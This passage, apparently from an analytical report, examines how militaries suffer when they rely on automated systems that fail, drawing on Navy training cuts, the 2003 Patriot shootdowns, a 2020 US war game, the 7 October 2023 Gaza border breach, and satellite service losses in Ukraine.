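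The discs were at most a distant cause of the 2017 collisions. The newest officers by then had taken a classroom course, and the old school might not have taught this console anyway. But officers who had started with the discs were in mid-career, and some would have been supervising the newcomers. The Maritime Executive's *US Navy releases fleetwide readiness review* reports that the Navy's review after the collisions blamed declining readiness across the surface fleet partly on the training cuts, the longer working week and the smaller crews.

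GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019) reports that early-career officers had been getting 174 hours of ship-driving training and that the Navy planned to give them 535 by 2021. The new simulator centres and courses would cost about $467.5 million through 2025. At $50 million a year, the discs had saved perhaps $350 million over about seven years of use, which is less than the later cost, though the two sums don't pay for the same training.

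### Has AI already cost military jobs?

Documenting a cut would require evidence that posts existed one year and were gone the next, and an official record that AI was the reason. Forecasts and announcements are not enough, though they can influence planners.

*How AI Will Transform the Army Workforce*, a forecast by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, compares 131 kinds of US Army officer with similar civilian jobs to estimate how much of their daily work current AI could heavily affect. The estimates are 25% for infantry officers, about 47% for intelligence officers and 64% for family doctors. They measure how much of the work AI could change, not how much it could take over, so a budget office that cut nearly half the intelligence posts because of the 47% figure would be misreading it. SCSP wants the army to spend every hour saved on training and readiness.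 The wartime estimates for combat officers rest on a survey of only ten people.

The older systems that Maven replaced were software, so replacing them doesn't show that any posts were cut. A small targeting staff working with Maven doesn't prove a cut either, since the army may have kept the other posts and given the people in them different work.

None of this shows that an armed force has abolished posts because of AI. Outsiders would find such cuts hard to identify, because a service short of money or recruits has other reasons to shrink a headquarters and may mention AI only to make the decision sound better.

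### Why lost people and equipment are slow to return

If the 80 people who left the hypothetical headquarters still work nearby, their commander could have them back within a day, though out of practice. If they have left the army, it has to recruit and train replacements. It can hire a new lieutenant fairly quickly, but not a major with 12 years' experience of targeting. Senior Navy officials told GAO that it could take 16 years or more to know whether the new training was producing better ship captains, because today's trainees need that long to reach command.

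A navy that decides to restore its crews may still lack the sailors to fill them. After GAO criticized how the Navy calculated crew sizes, the Navy recalculated and found that its main class of destroyer needed 32 more sailors per ship. Meanwhile, GAO reported in 2021 that the fleet's shortage of sailors, measured against what its ships required, had grown from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020. Some of that increase may simply reflect more realistic requirements.

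An organization can also lose the right to do its own work. The 2016 review of the Littoral Combat Ship recommended that Navy teams take over some of the maintenance from contractors. Five years later, the Navy still lacked technical data for systems including the gas turbines, steering and radar, because the contractors owned the data. Navy leaders and the fleet disagreed about how many teams to create. The Navy expected contractors and sailors to do the same tasks during the handover, while the contractors taught the sailors.

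Retired equipment can also be hard to replace. When a factory closes a production line, its workers find other jobs and its suppliers may stop making the parts, so a military that wants its old radios back in the middle of a war could wait years for them. Mark Hagerott, a former US Navy officer, argues in Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* that early choices of technology tend to become permanent. He would slow the retirement of proven equipment that works without a network, at least while nobody can tell which side will have the advantage in cyber warfare. His opinion piece doesn't estimate what keeping the old equipment would cost.

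### What the savings can buy

Keeping spare people in a crew or staff also makes them unavailable for other work. Under the original plan, the 170 sailors on one frigate could have crewed about three Littoral Combat Ships. For a navy that can't recruit enough sailors, three ships with thin crews may be worth more than one with a full crew, even if one of the three sometimes has to stay in port. The argument is weaker if the savings depend on hundreds of extra people ashore, as they did here, but it isn't wrong in principle.

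The Littoral Combat Ship programme did have some success in replacing experience at sea with technology. Its officers had few chances to practise aboard, so the Navy trained them repeatedly in advanced simulators, which, unlike the discs, made them practise the task itself. The Navy says these officers often handled ships better than officers from other classes of ship, and it modelled its new training for the whole fleet on theirs.

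Airlines have also cut crews successfully. Early Boeing 747s carried two pilots and a flight engineer, while the later 747-400 needs only the two pilots. Regulators had to approve the smaller crew before airlines could fly passengers with it. The Navy had no such check on the Littoral Combat Ship. When Freedom sailed with its ten extra sailors, the Navy had not finished a full study of how many people the ship needed, and GAO did not expect that study until 2015.

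## Doctrine that assumed the system would work: Patriot in 2003 and a 2020 US war game

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people in them. Each time, soldiers had a chance to prevent the launch, but the Army had taught them to trust the system, and its procedures made little allowance for system errors. In a Pentagon war game in October 2020, the US side lost badly with a plan that relied on its networks, and those networks failed almost at once. Neither case involved today's kind of AI, but both show what can happen when doctrine assumes a system will work, even if nobody has cut the staff.

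### How Patriot classified targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computer tracks whatever the radar detects and uses each object's speed, position and flight path to classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The battery also sends a coded radio query called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and a person has to approve each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires at anything that meets the criteria unless a person stops it.

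John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains the origin of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, an older system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly objects would be in the way. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

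That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step. The Army was very pleased with Patriot's performance, although outside scientists disputed how many Scuds it had hit. Based on this one short war, the Army reorganized around the automatic mode years after fielding it, shortening the crews' training and staffing them with less experienced soldiers. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default in official Army guidance, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

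### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry, the aircraft had just begun its descent when its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, regardless of which ones Iraq had. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them.

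The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry thought this lack had made the accident more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

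The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and taught them little about recognizing false alarms. They fired. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The Tornado shootdown is therefore a better example of bad doctrine than of a careless crew. The rules allowed a battery to fire in self-defence largely on the computer's classification, and the main check on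 that classification, the IFF query, could fail without the Patriot or Tornado crew knowing.

### The F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot thought the battery was Iraqi and fired at it. Nobody was hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any more launches. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed about a week after the F-16 incident. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its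 own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

Commanders had improvised the standby rule as a fallback within days, and it worked only if people remembered under pressure what the automatic mode would do next. Hawley says the officer either didn't know or had forgotten. The McCain's crew made a similar mistake with their backup steering mode.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. The crews had no manual fallback, because people can't work fast enough to run such an engagement by hand. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have needed to stop.

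For the rest of the invasion, then, the coalition had roughly the missile defence of a force without Patriot. It would have been worse off than such a force if its commanders had put troops in places that only Patriot made safe. The public findings don't show whether they did.

### Why the same rules could suit another war

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The full report is classified, but the board published a summary. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

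On the friendly-fire incidents, the board found that IFF had performed very poorly. It also found that air defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It criticised the largely automatic procedures and the training to trust the software, which would both have made sense under heavy missile attack. But in this war there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

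That ratio makes even a very reliable system dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two shootdowns amount to roughly one mistake per 20,000 flights. But the batteries had only nine real missiles to shoot at, so two of their 11 targets were friendly aircraft. The Army was applying rules meant for a war with a great many incoming missiles. If Iraq had fired 400, the same two mistakes would have been about one target in 200, and trusting the computer would have looked sensible.

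The board recommended giving operators more control. By 2017, Hawley writes, the Army had accepted that the system is not always right and was teaching crews to question its classifications. But the Army had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes as in 2003.

Hawley also shares Bainbridge's doubt that people can supervise such a system reliably. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

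### Faults that the Army already knew about

Kane and Chaudhry use Patriot as a warning against fielding automated systems before anyone has identified how they fail. They add that Patriot was far more mature and narrower in purpose than the language models the Pentagon now aims to deploy within 30 days of their release. The comparison is fair, but people had identified many of Patriot's failures well before 2003. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had performed badly in many training exercises and said it was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. Hawley had warned colleagues against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, one of the investigating team's lead specialists told him that the paper had predicted everything.

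Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) adds that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in crew training. More testing would not have helped much if the Army ignored the results.

Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. The Army and its contractor, Raytheon, fixed the requirements at the start and heard from soldiers only when the system was nearly finished and major changes were too expensive. He finds the same pattern in 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers. The battery's computer lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had written a fix but didn't prioritize it because they assumed that crews would restart the computer more often.

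He doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better in 2003, because they had so little time and information. The British finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado suggests otherwise. But training crews to hold their fire is also dangerous, because a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may die.

### The Navy's Aegis

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, the system that defends US Navy warships. The Navy had similar equipment but different doctrine, so if the equipment caused the shootdowns, the Navy should have had similar trouble. Both systems can leave identification to a person, identify targets automatically, or launch missiles without human input while a person stands by to stop them.

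The Army made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training relied on rote drills. The Navy prefers to let people decide. Several qualified sailors work to identify each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may not be working properly.

The Navy's system, Aegis, was nevertheless involved in a far deadlier mistake in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

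Ding puts part of the blame on Aegis. By one reconstruction, the system had automatically reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew looked up the old number, they would have seen the wrong aircraft's data. If so, the crew may have trusted the system too readily.

The comparison shows that two services can use similar automation in very different ways, but it can't show which way is safer. Nobody has published how often each service's crews made the right decision, and their accidents happened in very different fighting. The training manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. It also requires sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. That rule is risky, because a Navy crew following it could have shot down the Tornado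 too.

### When people defer to AI

Doctrine has more effect if people are already inclined to accept a machine's answer. Horowitz and Kahn measured that inclination in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, with only 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

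People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

People were also slightly more likely to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, although its advice was no more likely to be right. An official assurance that a system works can therefore make people rely on it more, even if the assurance is unfounded.

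These participants were civilians with nothing at stake. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The cadets had also done better in the practice rounds, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, though the number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who had already answered correctly and so had nothing to change.

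The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Relying on the Army's assurances is a good habit if they are accurate, but it would have given little protection in 2003, when the Army was telling crews to trust Patriot. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin warn that procedures can require people to trust a system more than they should, and that this can do harm even when individuals have no automation bias.

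Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute that nobody yet knows how strong automation bias will be in Army units under combat stress. He cites NASA experiments in which flight crews using electronic checklists followed wrong prompts more often than crews using paper ones, and talked to each other less before deciding. He wants the Army to run similar experiments at its combat training centres, with tired soldiers and unreliable communications.

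### The October 2020 war game

General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the war game at a defence industry event in July 2021. It tested the first version of the Joint Warfighting Concept, the Pentagon's plan for how the services would fight together. Hyten said the concept "failed miserably", according to Defense One's *‘It Failed Miserably’* (2021).

The concept assumed that US forces would have information everywhere they needed it, as they had since the first Gulf War. In the game, they lost access to their networks almost immediately. They had also massed their ships and aircraft to support one another, which made them easy targets for long-range missiles. The officers playing the enemy knew what to expect because they had studied American methods for 20 years. Defense News (2021) quotes Hyten blaming both the reliance on information and the lack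 of a way to concentrate forces for an attack and then scatter them to survive. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the defeat came from losing the networks.

The name and details of the game are classified. Defense News describes the opponent as China, and an unnamed official told Defense One that one scenario was a battle for Taiwan. The press accounts don't explain how the networks failed or whether they came back. They also don't describe what US commanders tried to do without the networks, which would show whether the commanders had any fallback.

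The Joint Chiefs replaced the concept with Expanded Maneuver, in which units would spread out to survive but still strike together. Hyten wanted the military to be ready to use it by 2030. He issued directives on supplying forces under attack, coordinating long-range strikes, linking command across the services, and gaining an information advantage.

The new concept seems to rely on networks at least as heavily as the old one. The War Zone notes that many of its ideas build on the information-sharing networks the Pentagon was already pursuing. *DOD Focuses on Aspirational Challenges in Future Warfighting* (Vergun, 2021), an official account of Hyten's speech, describes the goal as a "combat cloud" that holds all information and is available anywhere at any time. Scattered units that have to strike at the same moment probably need to communicate more than massed ones do. Hyten called the plan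 for coordinated strikes aspirational and extremely difficult.

Under the new concept, units that lose contact would fall back on mission command, in which a senior commander sets the goal and junior officers decide how to reach it. The units would reconnect briefly when they could to collect new information, then go back to fighting on their own. In Schneider's terms, this would make the force digitally enabled rather than dependent. But Hyten described mission command as something his generation learned as young lieutenants, and officers who have always had a network may need to learn it from scratch.

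If the war game's designers decided beforehand that the networks would fail on the first day, the game tested only how the plan would hold up without them, not whether China could make them fail. Forces in Ukraine have since lost networks in a real war. Patriot's failures were real, but no enemy caused them. An enemy who knew how the computer classified targets might have caused many more, although crews under heavy attack would also have had better reason to trust the computer.

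In his published remarks, Hyten doesn't mention a second run of the game with a US force trained from the start to fight without networks. That force might also have lost, perhaps faster.

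## The Gaza border barrier on 7 October 2023

Three years after the Pentagon's war game, Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, planned a real attack that targeted the systems Israel's border defence relied on. On 7 October 2023, its fighters disabled cameras, remote-controlled guns and communication towers along the border. They broke through the fence in more than a hundred places and captured army bases behind it. About 1,200 people died, most of them civilians, and the attackers took 251 hostages.

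Israel had put fewer soldiers on the border because it trusted the barrier, which makes this the closest real case to the invented headquarters. But Israel also believed that Hamas would not attack, and it might have posted just as few soldiers for that reason alone.

### What Israel built

Israel finished the barrier in December 2021, after three and a half years of work. It is 65 kilometres long and cost about $1.1 billion, according to World Israel News' *Israel completes anti-tunnel border wall with Gaza* (2021). Israel was mainly worried about tunnels, which Hamas had used to get fighters into the country during the 2014 war. Defense News' *Israel announces completion of security barrier around Gaza* (2021) describes radar, underground sensors to detect digging, and a "smart fence" 6 metres high with sensors and cameras. The part that runs into the sea had a remote-controlled weapon,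 according to *Israel completes ‘iron wall’ underground Gaza barrier* (2021).

The cameras and remote-controlled guns on land were older than the new fence. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes how they worked at Nahal Oz, a base near the border. Young women soldiers, known as lookouts, sat in a windowless room, each watching three screens with five views apiece. When someone came too close to the fence, a lookout marked the spot on the screen, which set off a siren and sent the location to commanders or troops in the field. Soldiers in the same room also controlled a machine gun on a border post a couple of miles away.

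Much of the detection was automatic. The historian Wagner (2024) describes several layers of automated sensors in the air, on the ground and underground. But soldiers in the room at Nahal Oz judged what a person on the screen was doing and controlled the gun. The border defence therefore depended less on AI than on cameras, electricity and radio links.

AI had a clearer role in intelligence. Roni Numa, a retired general, is investigating why the army misjudged a Hamas attack plan that it had obtained years earlier. He said he was shocked to find serious people in the units who thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). He was describing what people believed, and didn't say how many specialists had gone. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had separately found that its analysts' knowledge of Hamas's language,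 culture and religion had declined.

### The soldiers behind the fence

When the attack began, Israel had 671 soldiers on the Gaza border and crews for 14 tanks, according to Ynetnews' *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*, which draws on an IDF inquiry. JTA's *The IDF just released its report on Oct. 7* (2025) puts the number of soldiers at 767. Either figure amounts to 10 to 12 soldiers per kilometre. By midday about 5,500 attackers had crossed the border.

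The first inquiries, released in February 2025, found that confidence in the barrier had led the army to station fewer troops on the border, as Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The size of the reduction can't be determined without a figure for the years before the barrier. The army also had other reasons, including moving forces to the West Bank, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, which relies partly on early assessments that Israeli officials gave The New York Times.

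Nahal Oz was short of soldiers because the attack came on a Saturday, and the general staff let bases send about half their combat troops home at weekends. According to Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, the base had 162 soldiers that morning, of whom 81 were combat troops and 91 had weapons. One soldier guarded the gate, and a squad of four was on standby to defend the whole base.

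Planners had prepared for a much smaller attack. Southern Command, the regional headquarters, assumed that at worst about 70 attackers would cross at two points. One of the border division's emergency reserve battalions was away training in the Golan Heights, at the other end of the country. The air force had no plan for repelling a mass ground assault. In remarks that Madan reprints, Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser, explained the lack of preparation by saying, "The army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible."

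The barrier's designers meant it to control mass protests and stop small groups, according to the IDF's account in Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Yet the military expected the barrier, together with intelligence and other defences, to prevent a large ground invasion, which the designers hadn't promised. As with Patriot, the assumed performance was well above what the designers had intended.

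### The first half hour

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. with a barrage of about 1,400 rockets and mortar shells. Under its cover, nearly 1,200 fighters headed for the fence. Soldiers took shelter, as they had learned to do. Snipers shot at the cameras, while small commercial drones dropped explosives. C4ISRNET's *Hamas drones helped catch Israel off guard, experts say* (2023) describes Hamas videos in which one drone hits the generators of a communication tower and another apparently blows up a machine-gun turret. The army denied that a cyberattack had caused the blackout.

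At first, the lookouts at Nahal Oz could see the attack well. At 6:31 one of them spotted a group of fighters approaching the fence and reported them by radio. Another reported the first explosion at 6:33. By 6:42 their commander was giving all nearby forces the positions of attackers and Israeli units. An officer in the control room tried to shoot the attackers with a remote-controlled weapon, according to the BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas*. Then the screens began to go dark as gunmen hit more cameras.

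The nearby troops had a warning, but they were few and struggled to act on it. The lookouts tried to get mortar fire onto a gap in the fence but failed, which Ynetnews attributes to communication problems and fighting at the outpost where the mortars were. The Jerusalem Post reported that the division's superiors knew little that morning and, in another article, that a commander who was away from Nahal Oz had taken some of the communications equipment with him.

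Two tank crews reached the base at 6:46 and killed several attackers, but then drove on towards the border. They had been trained to get to the fence as fast as possible, because that was where the enemy would be. They hadn't noticed other attackers already at the base, and left them behind.

The alarm code "purple rain" once told soldiers to take up fighting positions, because heavy mortar fire might be the start of a ground assault. By 2023 soldiers mainly took it as a rocket warning. A phone video from 6:30 shows some of them laughing in a shelter, a few still in their sleepwear. This change in how soldiers responded to the alarm is deskilling, but the barrier wasn't necessarily the cause, since years of rocket fire without a ground assault could have had the same effect.

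Shortly after 7:00 the lookouts had to leave their screens and hid in an office inside the control room, behind doors with electric locks. At about 11:00 the power failed and the locks released, leaving the room open to the gunmen, who later set it on fire. Ynetnews reports that power cuts had also disabled the security cameras in the nearby kibbutz, a communal village. The local council would have had to pay for a backup generator.

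### Headquarters without a picture

The army's headquarters in Tel Aviv understood the attack far less well than the lookouts did. At 6:38 the Gaza Division, which was responsible for the border, declared its highest infiltration alert, assuming that about 70 attackers were coming through at four to eight places. At 8:29 headquarters was receiving reports of only 55% of the incidents under way, and at 10:00 only 61%.

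Damage to the communication towers was part of the reason. *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, concludes that the drones created blind spots and kept units from coordinating. But Hamas also besieged the division's headquarters, where many commanders were together, and the division's commander, Avi Rosenfeld, didn't tell his superiors how bad things were. According to The Jerusalem Post, he phoned an air force general at 9:47 to beg for help. The air force puts the decision to bomb along the whole border at around 10:05, and Southern Command puts it at 10:20. The operations inquiry puts the order at 9:40.

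A New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Irish Times' *Investigation* (2023), found that soldiers without a clear picture of the attack set up WhatsApp groups and took targeting information from social media. Commanders told helicopter pilots to find targets in news reports and on the messaging app Telegram. Even with more aircraft, the pilots would have had trouble telling attackers from soldiers and civilians, and one officer told the inquiry that he wouldn't have known what to do with 100 fighter jets.

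Help reached different places at different times. Units from the Egyptian border arrived at the southern end of the Gaza border at about 7:30 a.m. The first reinforcements reached Nahal Oz base at 1:30 p.m., seven hours after the attack began. Residents of Kibbutz Be'eri also fought almost alone for seven hours, according to The Times of Israel's *For first 7 hours, residents fought terrorists almost alone*. The army had largely stopped the assault by 1:00 p.m. and announced at 5:00 p.m. that it had regained control of the area, although it was still fighting attackers that night.

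Accounts of how long the division was out of action range from six hours, in TRT World's *Israeli army admits 'colossal failure' in October 7 probe* (2025), to nearly ten in JTA's. Rosenfeld denies that it collapsed. In Ynetnews' *‘Can you guarantee it won't happen again?’*, he says the lights in his war room may have gone out for ten minutes, but that the real failure was in intelligence.

### More soldiers and no barrier

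Israel might not have done better with no barrier and more soldiers. If it had kept twice as many on the border, or about 1,340, they would have slightly outnumbered the first wave. But they would have been spread over 65 kilometres, while Hamas could choose where to cross.

The fighting in the south suggests that a mobile reserve with armour could have made a large difference, and may have been worth more than extra soldiers in fixed posts. Women tank crews from the Egyptian border kept two battalions of Hamas's elite force from seizing villages near Kerem Shalom, although they weren't guarding that stretch of fence when the attack began.

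The Nahal Oz base was poorly prepared as well as short of defenders. About 65 fighters attacked it in the first half hour. The base had 81 combat troops, but many were out on patrol or fighting elsewhere, and only 18 soldiers seem to have been defending it when the assault began. The army had locked the machine guns in storage, left the watchtowers empty and never practised defending the base. Hamas had built a model of the base to train on and had timed how long a tank would take to arrive.

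The nearby Paga outpost had similar weaknesses. A ten-month inquiry found that the troops there had never drilled for a large assault and lacked the equipment and prepared defences to meet one (Ben Kimon, 2026, *IDF probe*). They fought for hours, and 18 of them died. More soldiers with the same preparation might have held out longer, but some of them would also have been killed.

The best argument that the barrier left Israel weaker than it would have been without one is that soldiers who knew they were the only defence might have prepared better. They would have had more reason to man the towers at dawn and keep the machine guns ready. But the investigators at Nahal Oz also blamed weekend leave, a relaxed civilian atmosphere and a base shared by units that didn't know one another, all of which could have developed behind an ordinary fence.

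Removing the barrier would also have made tunnels easier to use. The IDF found that the underground wall had forced Hamas to look for other ways in, so the wall served at least part of its purpose. Without it, a larger force might have faced attackers coming out of tunnels behind its positions as well as across the fields.

Israel would probably have cut the extra soldiers anyway, because it believed Hamas was deterred. If it had taken the threat seriously enough to keep them, it could have kept them behind the barrier, with a tank reserve and a plan for losing the cameras. That combination would very likely have held better than the barrier or the soldiers alone. Even a simple obstacle could have helped. Israel Ziv, a former head of IDF operations, told the BBC that a minefield 50 or 60 metres deep would have delayed Hamas for a few hours.

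Israel's losses are good evidence that it needed a better fallback, but weak evidence that it would have been stronger if it had never built the barrier. Comparing the periods before and after the new fence also can't isolate the technology's effect, because Israel was already using the remote-controlled guns and cameras years earlier.

### Did Israel depend on the barrier or misjudge Hamas?

The IDF's inquiries blamed the failure mainly on its misreading of Hamas. After an 11-day war in May 2021, Israel thought it had deterred the group. It considered Gaza a lesser threat than Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and expected warning of any war. A summary by the Center for Israel Education lists overreliance on surveillance technology as only one of six findings, alongside intelligence failures and poor operational preparation.

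Israel had also known how Hamas might attack the barrier. The Times of Israel's *Israel obtained, ignored Hamas document laying out Oct. 7 attack plan* reports that officials had Hamas's 40-page attack plan at least a year earlier and dismissed it as unrealistic. The plan called for a rocket barrage and for drones to knock out the security cameras, according to the New York Times article quoted in The Western Journal's *NYT Makes Bombshell Claim That Israel Massively Dropped the Ball*. In July 2022 a senior officer ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nothing came of the order, and as with Patriot, a weakness identified in advance went unfixed.

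To Vima's *How the massacre of Israeli female soldiers came to symbolize Oct. 7* reports that the lookouts also warned for months, with increasing urgency, that Hamas seemed to be preparing a major attack, but their superiors dismissed the warnings. One of the core inquiries concluded that nobody had detected any sign of the attack in advance, even at the lowest intelligence level. That is hard to reconcile with the Nahal Oz inquiry, which acknowledged that the lookouts had clearly warned of the threat but didn't investigate how commanders had responded.

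These warnings weaken the case against the technology, because the lookouts had seen something important on the cameras and commanders ignored it. But commanders also depended on intercepted communications. Hamas leaders used channels they knew Israel was tapping to say they didn't want war, and Israeli intelligence believed them. *7 key takeaways from the Israeli military's report* (Wolf and Friling, 2025) quotes senior officers who later admitted they had been "addicted to the precise intelligence". A working system can do more harm than a broken one if an enemy uses it to mislead its owner, and spare cameras or generators would not have prevented that.

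Political leaders influenced where the army put its attention and troops. Three months before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the military to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank and to calm the Gaza front. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' priorities reinforced the mistaken view of Hamas, and that no technical or organizational reform can remove this source of surprise.

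Rosenfeld's view that intelligence was the real failure has some support. A later IDF review, covered in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, concluded that the air force and navy could have responded faster if the alarm had come earlier. With a day's notice, Israel could have brought soldiers back from leave and moved tanks into position, and the same barrier might have held. But Rosenfeld doesn't explain what the division was supposed to do if no warning came. The review also found that the air force had no effective response to low-flying threats, and it couldn't have developed one overnight even with a better intelligence estimate.

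The belief in deterrence probably explains more than reliance on the barrier does, because it can account for the missing war plan, the locked-up machine guns, the weekend leave and the trust in the fence. Reliance on the barrier better explains why so few soldiers stood behind it and why two tank crews drove past the enemy to reach it. The two also reinforced each other, since a commander who thinks a large attack is impossible has no reason to ask what happens if the cameras fail.

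### What Israel has changed

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*, from October 2026, reports that the number of Israeli forces assigned to alert and reserve duties has more than doubled. That figure covers all of Israel's borders, so it doesn't show how many soldiers are guarding the one with Gaza.

The army's plans now also assume that deterrence and advance warning may both fail. It will base readiness on what an enemy can do, review its attack scenarios every six months and hold more surprise drills. It plans to strengthen firepower and intelligence gathering along the borders, and to make its headquarters better able to keep working when information is poor.

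The Israeli military moved part of its defence around Gaza forward, into a buffer zone inside the territory. By 2025 it had a chain of posts there, mostly manned by reservists, according to Ynetnews' *Hamas preserves 20,000 fighters while targeting IDF patrols in buffer zone attacks*. The soldiers at these posts still use surveillance equipment, but they are also in position to fight. This requires many soldiers and exposes them to attack.

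The October Council, a group of bereaved families and survivors, doubts that the army has changed enough. In August 2026 it published testimony from soldiers, lookouts and security officials, who said that Hamas was testing the new line inside Gaza, that troops were stretched, and that people were still afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*). If they are right, Israel has added soldiers but has not fixed one of the reasons it was surprised.

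## Losing satellite navigation and Starlink in the war in Ukraine

Both armies in the war in Ukraine have lost services they relied on and had to keep fighting without them. In 2023, Russian jamming ruined the accuracy of some of Ukraine's GPS-guided weapons. In July 2025, a software fault cut Ukrainian units off from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for two and a half hours. SpaceX shut Russian units out of Starlink in February 2026. Since October 2026, speed limits have repeatedly hampered Ukrainian drones that use Starlink's military version.

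Each time, the army that lost the service could do less than it could the day before, but it wasn't necessarily weaker than an army that had never had the service. The Russians may have been weaker than such an army for a few days in February 2026, but most of the evidence suggests that the Ukrainians were not.

### The fall in Excalibur's accuracy

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. According to *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025), Excalibur hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, and most misses happened because soldiers had reported the wrong coordinates. By August 2023, at the height of Ukraine's offensive, it hit 6% of the time.

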